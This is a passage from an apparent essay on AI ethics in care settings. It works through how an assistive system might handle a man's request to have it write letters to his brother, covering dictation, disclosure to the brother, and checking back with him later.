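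Together, these duties suggest a reasonable way to handle the letters. The system should ask Ben what he finds hard about them and offer to take dictation. It should remind him, once, that his brother is the only person outside whom he still writes to, and the advocate should know about his request. If he still wants the system to write the letters, it should do so, since Ben can let someone else write for him. But it should tell his brother who is writing, because Ben can't consent to deception on his brother's behalf. The system shouldn't count the arrangement as a success just because Ben is pleased, and it should ask him again in a few months whether he would like to write a letter himself.
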